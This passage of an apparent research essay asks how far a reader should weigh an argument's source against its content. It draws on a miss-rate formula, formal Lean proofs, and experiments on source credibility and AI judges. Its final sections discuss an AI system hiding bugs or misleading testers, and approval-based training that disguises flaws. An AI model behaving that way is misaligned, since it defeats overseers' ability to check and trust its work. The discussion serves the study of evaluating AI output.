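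She would not need such a figure if she could see for herself whether an argument was sound, meaning that it is valid and all its premises are true. No sound argument has a false conclusion, so the 0.1 in the repeated-attempts example would become zero, however many attempts the source made. The twentieth draft was weaker evidence because some false claims come with flawed texts that readers find convincing. Few safety cases are proofs, though, so a regulator can rarely avoid the problem this way.

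## Whether checking an argument removes the need to know its source

Deductive proofs are the hardest case for the view that readers should care who wrote an argument, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a reader who checks the steps can miss an error. Suppose a graduate student checks two thirty-page proofs and finds no mistake in either. One is by a mathematician who has published for decades without a retraction, and the other is by an amateur whose last nine proofs were all wrong. It seems reasonable for her to be more confident in the first proof, even though both passed the same check.

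### How good the check has to be

Let s be the share of a source's arguments that are sound. Let m be the reader's miss rate, the probability that her check passes a flawed argument. For simplicity, assume that sound arguments always pass.

Take 1,000 arguments from a source with s = 0.2. The 200 sound ones all pass. If the reader's miss rate is 0.3, so do 240 of the 800 flawed ones. She has then passed 440 arguments, of which 200 are sound, so she should be about 45% confident that any one of them is sound. In general, after an argument passes,

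confidence that it is sound = s / (s + (1 − s)m)

| Miss rate | Source with s = 0.95 | Source with s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every flawed argument passes) | 95% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 83% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 0.00001 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If a check passes every flawed argument, the reader has only the source's record to go on. As the check approaches perfection, the source stops mattering. In between, a good source makes up for a poor check. For a reader to be 99% confident in an argument that passes, the check can miss about one in five flawed arguments from the better source, but only about one in 400 from the worse one.

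The smaller the student's miss rate, the closer she comes to Arthur's position in Yudkowsky's example, where the argument screened off its author.

The formula calculates her confidence that the argument is correct, but a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If half the flawed proofs she fails to catch are of true theorems, her 45% confidence in the amateur's proof becomes about 73% confidence in the theorem.

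She could also ask colleagues to check it. If five readers each have a miss rate of 0.3 and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the error in only about one in 400 flawed proofs. If none of them finds an error, she can be 99% confident in the amateur's proof. But people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. If 5% of flawed proofs contain an error that no reader would notice, her confidence can't rise above 83% however many people she asks. The miss rate may also be higher for some sources than for others, for instance if an author has learned what readers overlook.

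### Evidence about one's own reasoning

The student's miss rate is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliably she has assessed her other evidence. The philosopher David Christensen, a leading defender of the importance of such evidence, thinks it can require a person to change her mind because it indicates that her earlier beliefs were less rational than they should have been.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield, 2025) discusses a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. At first she thinks the chances are even. She then reads her gauges, reasons about them and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, which impairs people's reasoning while everything seems normal to them. Pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance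 at this kind of problem. Ground control is wrong and she reasoned well, but she has every reason to believe the warning. Christensen and others think that her confidence should return to about 50%.

Several philosophers, including White, Kelly, Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson, reject this verdict. One reason is that information about the pilot doesn't change what the gauge readings support. The readings make it likely that she has enough fuel, whether or not her brain is short of oxygen. She has drawn the right conclusion from good evidence, so she seems to have no reason to abandon it. The point looks even stronger for a valid proof, which stays valid however tired its reader is.

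I think this is right about what the evidence supports, but it gives the pilot little help in deciding what to believe. A pilot who had misread the gauges would feel just as sure that she was following her evidence. If a hundred pilots received such warnings, most of them correct, and all kept their original conclusions, nearly half would be wrong about their fuel. In earlier work, Schoenfield distinguished the best procedure to follow from the best one to plan to follow. Believing what the evidence supports may be the best procedure for someone who carries it out correctly, but an airline that knows its pilots sometimes make mistakes in doing so should plan for them to take the warning seriously.

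Higher-order evidence also causes a problem for the Bayesian approach. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones is a question of logic, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would already know the answer and would never miss an error. She would also have settled, before take-off, how likely she was to have enough fuel given each possible set of gauge readings, and whether she later suffers from hypoxia has no bearing on that. If she lowers her confidence when ground control calls, she departs from her own earlier probabilities. Schoenfield points out that, oddly, a person in this position would expect to be more accurate if she responded to only part of her evidence than to all of it.

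This problem doesn't arise with faulty instruments. If a gauge is right about a yes-or-no question only half the time, reading it shouldn't change a person's confidence. Schoenfield therefore considers whether people can treat their own reasoning as an instrument. The pilot would begin 50% confident that the gauge readings support her having enough fuel. She would treat her own conclusion as a reading, become more confident, and return to 50% on learning that her reasoning was unreliable. The miss-rate formula treats the student's check in much the same way.

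Schoenfield argues that this approach becomes incoherent if the pilot is uncertain about what it is rational to believe. If she should be only 50% confident that the gauge readings support having enough fuel, then, given those readings alone, she should be only 50% confident that she has enough. So the readings alone don't support the conclusion, which contradicts the assumption in the example that they do. One could reply that the readings support it only in combination with her judgment about them. But if she accepted this, she would know that the readings alone supported neither answer, so she could hardly judge that they supported one.

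Schoenfield's tentative solution is that the pilot is instead uncertain about what she would think after careful reflection. Someone who is asked about the gauge readings may have no opinion after five seconds but a firm one after an hour. Before the hour is up, she can treat her later opinion as she would an expert's, and she can stop trusting it if she learns that she reflected under bad conditions. Schoenfield presents this as a sketch of how actual people reason and doesn't claim that it describes an ideal reasoner.

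It fits the student well because she doesn't know, when she opens the proof, whether she will find a mistake. The result of her check is therefore new information, and the formula estimates how strong that evidence is. Some philosophers worry that she would then need a second instrument to interpret the first, and so on, much as in Weatherson's regress. Schoenfield replies that only some complex reasoning needs this treatment, so the student can doubt her grasp of a thirty-page proof without doubting that two and two make four.

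### Proofs that a computer has checked

Even expert readers can remain unsure about a long proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and then said they were "99%" certain of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. In response, Hales started a project to check the proof by computer.

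*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually takes so many steps that a computer does the checking. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI systems became able to write formal proofs quickly, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. That proof and the one discussed next are both in Lean, the most popular formal proof system among mathematicians.

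On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read, and no conventional paper. Before the checks were complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was correct, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

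The formula shows why nobody needed to decide how trustworthy Claude was. Suppose only one in a thousand announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis were sound. If a check missed only one flawed proof in a million, a reader could still be 99.9% confident in a proof that passed. But she would have to trust that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means and that the checking program works.

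The first of these can fail without any error in the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone writing this in Lean might refer to "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would soon be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof even though it established less than readers thought.

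Readers can also assume that Lean code proves more than its authors claimed. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

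Sometimes the statement itself is too long to check easily. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. Until someone has, a reader still has a reason to care who or what wrote them.

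The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a short formal statement of it that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well before Alpöge's proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

The checker can fail too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published Lean code that seemed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败* (2026) reported that he then found the same method would make Lean accept an obviously false statement. The fault was in the kernel, the small program that checks each step, and Lean's developers fixed it the day they received the report.

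Using several checkers reduces this risk for the same reason that asking several readers does, provided they don't share the same faults. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have the kernel's bug. But according to the release note in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), a single malicious proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. An honest mistake is very unlikely to get past two programs with different faults, but someone trying to get a false proof past both might succeed. Multiplying their miss rates would therefore understate the risk from a hostile author.

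Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a stronger safeguard, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI system look for bugs in Lean to avoid writing a real proof unless someone asked it to, though some people had worried that AI systems would. His checker accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's own kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives instructions for repeating the checks. Breitner's checker takes less than four minutes on a sufficiently powerful computer.

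Most people who believe the result have not run any of these programs, so they rely on the testimony of people who have. Dozens of those people compiled the code and got the same outcome, and their testimony would be just as good if the proof had come from someone with a record of fraud.

People also had excellent reason to believe the theorem before they had a complete explanation of the proof that they could follow. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

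A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked for almost twelve years, without AI, on a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis. Vakil said that the draft looked good so far and that he had "great faith in Brian's judgement", referring to Brian Conrad, who had been studying it for months. Few people could quickly assess a draft that long, so Conrad's opinion was probably the best evidence most people had.

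According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, people using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours. The draft also contained a note reminding Masullo to state and prove its main theorems. The problems may be fixable, and Vakil didn't comment on whether the strategy would work. A reader deciding how seriously to take this draft had good reason to ask who Masullo and Conrad were, whereas who Alpöge and Claude were had almost no bearing on whether the Riemann hypothesis was true.

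### When the reader can't tell good arguments from bad

A proof checker could help the regulator with part of her ten pages. The developer might prove in Lean that the dosing program never recommends more than a certain dose, as long as sensor readings stay within a certain range. She could accept this without trusting the developer. But the proof wouldn't show whether that dose is safe for a frail patient, whether real sensors stay within the range, or whether there is an eighth hazard. For those questions, she has to rely on her own judgment and other people's, and her miss rate may be high.

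In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes how easily false arguments convinced him when he was young. He read books by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world, and they seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. This stopped only when he read other unorthodox historians, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but whose theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

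This let Alexander test his own judgment without knowing any ancient history. If five books contradict one another, at most one can be right, so a reader who finds all five convincing has been wrongly convinced at least four times. Alexander decided to accept what professional archaeologists believe and ignore arguments against it, even those he couldn't answer. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness. He points out that if false arguments seem as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. This is the first row of the table, where a reader's confidence in an argument depends entirely on its source.

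Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not when he is judging carefully constructed arguments that are known for being deceptive and are in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should be more cautious than he is, because a skilled arguer could talk them into almost anything.

One commenter replied that a careful outsider can often do better. She isn't a biologist, but she can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, whether a claim depends on one assumption or five, and whether the arithmetic is right. Another commenter answered that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and confident, yet thought global warming was a hoax. Both could be right, because simple checks catch some bad arguments, but people's sense of their own competence is a poor guide to how many bad arguments they miss. A better guide would be to test their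 judgment on arguments whose quality they can find out afterwards, or on several that can't all be right.

Another commenter recommended suspending judgment until reading the replies. In his experience, it eventually became clear which side was right, as in the dispute between creationists and evolutionary biologists. Alexander thought that dispute was unusual because experts had answered creationists point by point, which historians rarely do for writers like Velikovsky.

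A reader who defers to a source still has to choose one. Alexander struggled with this after reading a book that argued strongly that the medical establishment could be badly wrong about diet. He couldn't tell whether to dismiss its author as a crank like Velikovsky or stop trusting the establishment. He was glad that some people keep taking strange arguments seriously, because only they can discover that a basic, widely held belief is false. Readers who rely on a source's record also depend on such people, since someone had to check which of its earlier arguments were sound.

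## How people weigh the source of an argument in experiments

A reader may know how reliable a source is and still discount its arguments too much or too little. Psychologists have studied how readers weigh sources by giving them the same argument under different names. These experiments measure how much the name changes readers' judgments, but to tell whether that change is justified, someone must also measure how often the source is right.

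### A journal and a junk email

On the Bayesian theory, the strength of an argument's content and the reliability of its source multiply, so extra evidence should strengthen an argument more when its source is trusted. Hahn and colleagues tested this on 97 sixth-form pupils in South Wales. The pupils read short dialogues on four topics. In one, a speaker says that a new drug is safe because one experiment (or, in another version, fifty) found no side effects. He read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email from "excitingnews". The pupils rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be.

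Participants gave higher ratings when the source was better and when there was more evidence, and the extra evidence raised ratings more when it came from the better source. Across the four topics, changing the source made more difference than changing the amount of evidence. This result depends on how different the experimenters made the two sources and the two amounts of evidence, so it doesn't show that people generally care more about sources. Replacing the junk email with a respected newspaper would probably have made the source matter less.

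The second experiment asked 120 undergraduates about their own beliefs before and after they read an advertisement for an invented energy drink. The text came from either a consumer watchdog or the same junk email. The strongest version cited tests in which athletes ran faster, a weaker one quoted satisfied sportsmen, and the weakest praised the drink's bubbles and name. The source made a statistically significant difference only for the version that quoted sportsmen.

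It makes sense that attributing the argument about bubbles to a watchdog wouldn't make it convincing. The result for the strongest version is harder to reconcile with the simple model described earlier. In that model, if a reader starts near 50%, doubts about the source should reduce the argument's effect most when the message is strong, because an unreliable source may have made up the impressive result. Hahn and colleagues point out that none of the significant differences contradicts the theory. But only 20 people read each version from each source, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

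People can also react worse to an argument because it comes from an expert. Times Higher Education's *Findings* describes an experiment in which either a professor or a school student argued for a tunnel under Rotterdam harbour. The professor's expertise helped when the argument was strong or ambiguous, but people reacted far more negatively to a weak argument when it came from him. This may be sensible, since an expert who wants the tunnel would probably have found a strong argument if there were one, while a student might not have.

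### Whether the source is only a shortcut

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo introduced a rival account, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, in 1981. It holds that people who are able and motivated to think about a message judge it mainly by its arguments, while others rely on cues that take less effort, such as the speaker's expertise. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic study that fits this account. The source's reliability determined how persuasive the message was when the topic hardly affected the readers, but the strength of the argument mattered instead when the topic did affect them.

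In later versions of the model, even attentive readers can use the source as one more piece of evidence, so a regulator who notices herself responding to an author's name need not conclude that she wasn't concentrating. The remaining disagreement with the Bayesian theory is about how readers combine the source with the other information. Petty and a co-author describe the source as adding to the effect of that information, whereas in the Bayesian theory it changes how much the information is worth.

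*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* (Madsen and Wong, 2023) tested the two models on 260 people. Participants read about a woman making a choice, for example between two pairs of headphones. Half read about women who knew and cared about what they were buying, and half about women who did neither. A man then recommended one option. He was either well intentioned and knowledgeable or deceptive and poorly informed, and his argument was either strong or weak. Participants estimated how likely the woman was to follow his advice.

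From a starting point of 0.5, a reliable adviser raised the estimates by 0.26 on average and an unreliable one lowered them by 0.17. Strong arguments raised them by 0.11, while weak ones left them almost unchanged. Both source and argument mattered whether or not the woman was a careful thinker. Adding her carefulness to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained only from 55% to 56%.

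This is evidence against the idea that attentive people ignore sources, but it is weaker evidence about inattentive people, because the participants were predicting how a careless shopper would react and may have read every line carefully themselves. The descriptions also contained two statements about the man's reliability and only one argument, which could explain why the source had the larger effect. Source and argument interacted only when the woman was a careful thinker, which favours Petty and Cacioppo's emphasis on effort. Working out how much a good argument from an unreliable speaker is worth may take more thought than adding up the points for and against.

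### Surprising claims and trust

Readers also judge a source by its claims. Collins and colleagues first measured how the source affects people's ratings of a claim. They asked 99 people, mostly recruited through email lists at Lund University, to rate short claims from 0 to 10, then told them who had made each claim and asked them to rate it again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a specialist nurse or a drug addict.

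Reliable sources raised belief by an average of 1.84 points, while unreliable ones lowered it by 0.72. In a repeat with 79 people on an online work platform, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73. Undercutting alone would only have returned people to their first rating, so they treated what unreliable sources said as evidence that the claim was false. That would be justified if such speakers were wrong more often than right, but participants had little reason to think so. The valium example may be special, since a listener could suspect an addict of having a motive to recommend it.

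Another 131 people rated each source's reliability before and after learning what it had said. Ratings rose by 0.45 points after an expected claim and fell by 1.12 after an unexpected one. In the repeat, again with 79 people, ratings rose by a similar amount after expected claims but fell by only 0.20 after unexpected ones, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

In a final experiment, with no mention of reliability, 416 people read that a speaker had made an expected or an unexpected claim. They then rated a second claim by the same speaker, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They rated it 0.64 points higher after an expected claim, so people seem to draw conclusions about a source without being asked to. Collins and colleagues think this could help to polarise opinion, because each side would lose trust in the other merely for saying unexpected things.

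The same habit could lead an evaluator to distrust an author who has correctly identified an unfamiliar hazard. However, these speakers gave no reasons for their claims. A regulator who can follow the argument for an eighth hazard can discover that a surprising claim is right in a way the participants could not.

### Replies about the arguer

In *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), a study from Frans van Eemeren's research project in Amsterdam, 92 secondary-school pupils rated 48 short exchanges from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Replies that the researchers classed as ad hominem fallacies averaged 3.75, and sound replies averaged 5.29. The pupils rated direct attacks as the least reasonable (2.91), followed by allegations of a motive (3.9) and "you too" replies (4.45). In scientific discussions, they judged all three types unreasonable.

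Van Eemeren's project took this as support for the pragma-dialectical rule that nobody may stop an opponent from putting forward a view. But the examples of sound replies were also about the other person. For example, someone who claimed that his scientific integrity was impeccable was told that he had twice been caught tampering with results. The pupils may therefore have been separating relevant personal facts from irrelevant ones, which doesn't require a rule about who may speak.

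Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, adapted some of these exchanges but asked about belief. They had 32 psychology students read 16 dialogues. In one, a character has heard someone argue that Fords drive better, and a second character objects that this person knows nothing about cars. The students estimated how strongly the first character believed the claim before the objection and how strongly he should believe it afterward. The average estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.37, and the drop was about as large after the supposed fallacies as after the sound reply about tampering with results.

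The two studies don't contradict each other, because pupils in van Eemeren's study could call a reply unreasonable and still be persuaded by it. Oaksford and Hahn's result is evidence against the idea that people disregard a reply once it breaks a rule of discussion. But it is weak evidence that all types of personal attack work equally well, because the study had only one example of each type.

Their Bayesian model also explains why the effect of an attack on a speaker should depend on what the listener already believes. Suppose she first assumes that he is almost certainly reliable, then learns that the chance is only 50%. If she was undecided about his claim before he spoke, her confidence in it drops from nearly 100% to 75%. If she was already 80% sure, as she might be if the claim were that smoking is harmful, her confidence drops only to 92%.

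The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but this is limited evidence for it because Oaksford and Hahn adjusted four starting beliefs by hand to fit eight averages. They also assumed how far each attack lowered the speaker's reliability instead of asking the students. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) ran a stricter test in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*. They asked participants for the relevant probabilities, calculated what the participants ought to conclude, and found quantitative support for the Bayesian account without adjusting any numbers to fit the results.

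Courts sometimes direct jurors to ignore evidence of a witness's bad character. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) found that people were extremely sensitive to whether a personal attack was relevant as evidence, and they doubt that jurors could suppress this sensitivity. Their doubt is plausible, but the experiment concerned everyday arguments and didn't test whether a judge's direction works.

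### Fraud, money and sloppiness

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared criticism of scientists with criticism of their research. In the first experiment 439 American students, and in the second 199 adults, read unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how the average rating changed when they also read the criticism.

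| What readers learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
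| Many colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The effects of the first four criticisms didn't differ significantly from one another, and the last two had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the research to do more damage than criticism of the scientist alone. They suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty and motives than about ability. Alternatively, some readers may not have seen why a missing control group mattered, although the questionnaire presented it as a flaw.

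The claims were unfamiliar, so participants had little to judge them by except the scientist's statement and the criticism. Their answers therefore show how people treat testimony about research. Someone who could read the whole study might care less about who paid the scientist.

### Readers with expertise

Some researchers believe that mathematicians judge a proof without regard to its author. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested this in three experiments, reported in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*. The first involved 190 research mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 mathematics undergraduates. Some saw the arguments with the name of an eminent author, such as the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, and others saw them without a name.

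In some situations, both mathematicians and students found arguments more persuasive when the author was named. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain this with a model in which the author's name matters only when a reader is uncertain about an argument's mathematical status. This agrees with the miss-rate formula, in which the source matters less as the reader gets better at checking the argument. The experiment compared ratings of persuasiveness, not how often readers were correct, so it doesn't show that the mathematicians gave the name the right weight.

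Mathematicians also describe relying on other people's checks. *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* reports that Weber and Mejía-Ramos interviewed 17 research mathematicians about how they read proofs, and that one strategy they identified was relying on others who had already read the proof, such as reviewers. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident because of an authority, and sometimes are not fully convinced by a proof they have read themselves. Interviews can't measure how much a name changes anyone's verdict, but they make it less likely that the experimental result was just an effect of answering an online questionnaire.

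Doctors who read about a drug trial can't repeat it themselves. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent abstracts of invented trials to 503 specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 replied. The abstracts described trials of high, medium or low rigour, and either named a drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder or named no funder.

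In one experiment, doctors read abstracts describing trials of imaginary drugs. They could tell rigorous trials from poor ones, but they were also less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded its trial, with odds about half as high as for an NIH-funded trial. They also rated company-funded trials as less rigorous than trials with no named funder, although the described methods were the same. They may have suspected problems that an abstract wouldn't reveal. The effect of funding was similar at every level of rigour. This is a little surprising if funding only makes readers doubt a trial's results, because doubt should matter more for a rigorous trial, which gives the drug more support to begin with. The doctors might also prescribe differently to real patients.

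Reviewers also responded to names when they had a complete paper to read. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the junior researcher's.

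All the reviewers judged the same paper, so its quality can't explain the difference. Each reviewer could still have had some reason to use the author's name, because a referee rarely checks every calculation. The gap of 42 percentage points doesn't show how much the name changed anyone's confidence. If many reviewers were close to the line between rejecting the paper and asking for revisions, a small change in confidence could have changed their recommendations. Because the experiment used only one paper, it also can't show whether reviewers who trusted the laureate would usually be right.

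### Labels that name an AI system

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether people discount a message just because it is labeled as AI-written. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label.

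The messages moved people's support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. The study had enough participants that it would probably have detected a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

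One explanation is that the readers judged the reasons regardless of who wrote them. Another is that they trusted an "expert AI model" about as much as a human expert, in which case the source could still have mattered to them. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't attribute any message to a source that people distrust, such as a paid lobbyist.

A regulator might still pay attention to the label on a safety case. Opinions about student athletes depend partly on values, and readers have to take much less on trust in a short message than in a document reporting two thousand trials. The regulator might also react differently to a label that described how developers had trained the AI system, because "written by AI" gives very little information about reliability.

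### AI systems as judges

A stated source can also change how AI systems judge a statement. In *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models make 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. When the models saw no source, they largely agreed with one another. When the researchers attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with the statements less. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a model from a Chinese company.

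A person's nationality might occasionally be evidence of how well they know a subject or what they are free to say, but it is hard to see how it could justify lower ratings across such varied topics, particularly when the wording was identical. The study measured how much the models agreed with opinions, so it doesn't show that they would reject a sound calculation because of its author's nationality. It tested models from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

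This kind of bias is easier to measure in an AI judge than in a person. A regulator can't read the same ten pages twice as if for the first time, so researchers have to compare different groups of people. A developer can restart an AI judge, change only the author's name, and see whether each verdict changes. Removing the name would prevent this bias, but it would also stop the judge from considering whether the author had invented test results before.

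### Whether readers discount by the right amount

None of these experiments compared readers' confidence with how often the source is actually right, so they can't show whether readers discount its arguments by the right amount. Harris and colleagues came closest to an exact standard, but they compared people's conclusions with the probabilities those same people had stated. Someone who wrongly thinks that a source usually lies can pass that test by drawing conclusions consistent with that belief.

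People often adjust for the source in a reasonable direction. They give more weight to a scientific journal than to junk email, and mathematicians appear to use an author's name only where the argument leaves them in doubt. Even an experiment that doesn't measure how reliable sources are can reveal a mistake, if people treat two very different facts alike. In Barnes and colleagues' study, a financial interest, in this case a consultancy, lowered support about as much as fabricated data in the research itself. Fabrication removes nearly all of a study's support for its conclusion, whereas a consultant's study can be sound, so readers probably gave too much weight to the consultancy or too little to the fraud. They also seem to have given too little weight to sloppiness, since a scientist whom many colleagues consider careless is presumably more likely to have made an error.

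Errors in people's judgments can be hard to identify even when the right answer can be calculated. In a long series of experiments, participants watched someone draw coloured chips from a bag and judged what mixture the bag held. They usually changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest that some of this caution may have been reasonable, because the participants may not have fully trusted the experimenter, who had typically arranged the supposedly random draws in advance.

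The experiments on AI labels, company funding and famous authors lack a figure for how reliable the sources are on the kind of argument being judged. A better experiment would use arguments that experts had already found to be sound or flawed, from authors with known records. In the earlier miss-rate example, readers who missed 30% of flawed arguments should have been about 98% confident in an argument from the better source and 45% confident in one from the worse. Real readers in that position who reported 95% and 80% would be discounting the worse source too little, and those who reported 95% and 10% would be discounting it too much. This experiment would be fairly easy to arrange for short calculations but much harder for safety cases, because it may take years of use to discover which of them were wrong.

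## What is known about AI systems as authors of arguments

Evaluators cannot discount a source correctly unless they know how often it is right. Researchers have measured this for some AI systems on some kinds of work, and the results vary so much that a reader learns very little from knowing only that an AI wrote an argument.

### Judging the work and judging its author

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could check AI safety research done by AI systems. He distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines who produced it and how. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, or can look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

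People usually judge an argument partly by its content and partly by what they assume about its author, sometimes without noticing. Carlsmith imagines a police investigator who believes Bob's account of the night of a murder because it is detailed and consistent. Those qualities support the account only because Bob probably couldn't invent a false story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, so the detail and consistency would be weak evidence. Likewise, a convincing safety case is weak evidence if its author could write an equally convincing one for any system. A regulator who finds a ten-page safety case too coherent to be wrong is assuming that its author couldn't have made up something so coherent.

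Carlsmith's other example is an employer who reviews an employee's code. The review might catch every innocent mistake and still miss a bug the employee hid on purpose. The review is good enough only if the employer also has reason to think the employee isn't hiding bugs. So the same check can have a low miss rate for one author and a high one for another, even if they are equally skilled.

People often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get about AI systems, in which case people would need better ways to check the work itself. He suggests two ways to get more evidence about what a system is trying to do. Researchers can study how it behaves on problems they can grade, to predict how it will behave on harder ones they can't. They can also look inside the system for signs of its aims. A system that set out to mislead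 its testers could make the evidence from its behaviour unreliable, and perhaps the evidence from its internals too.

### How training on approval can raise the miss rate

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the system's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the system to score well with that model. A mistake lowers the rating only if the rater notices it. Training therefore most strongly discourages the mistakes raters notice, and those they overlook tend to remain.

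The effect of a change in an AI system on its readers depends on whether the system stops making obvious mistakes or only gets better at disguising them. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of 200 arguments are sound. Readers accept every sound argument, 10% of those with an obvious flaw and 90% of those with a subtle flaw.

| | Sound | Obvious flaw | Subtle flaw | Miss rate | Share of accepted arguments that are sound |
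|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| Training corrects mistakes | 150 | 10 | 40 | 74% | 80% |
| Training disguises mistakes | 100 | 10 | 90 | 82% | 55% |

The miss rate rises in both cases because most of the remaining flaws are subtle. But if training has corrected enough mistakes, a reader should trust an accepted argument more than before. The reader therefore needs to know how many mistakes training on approval has corrected, as well as how much harder it has made the remaining ones to spot.

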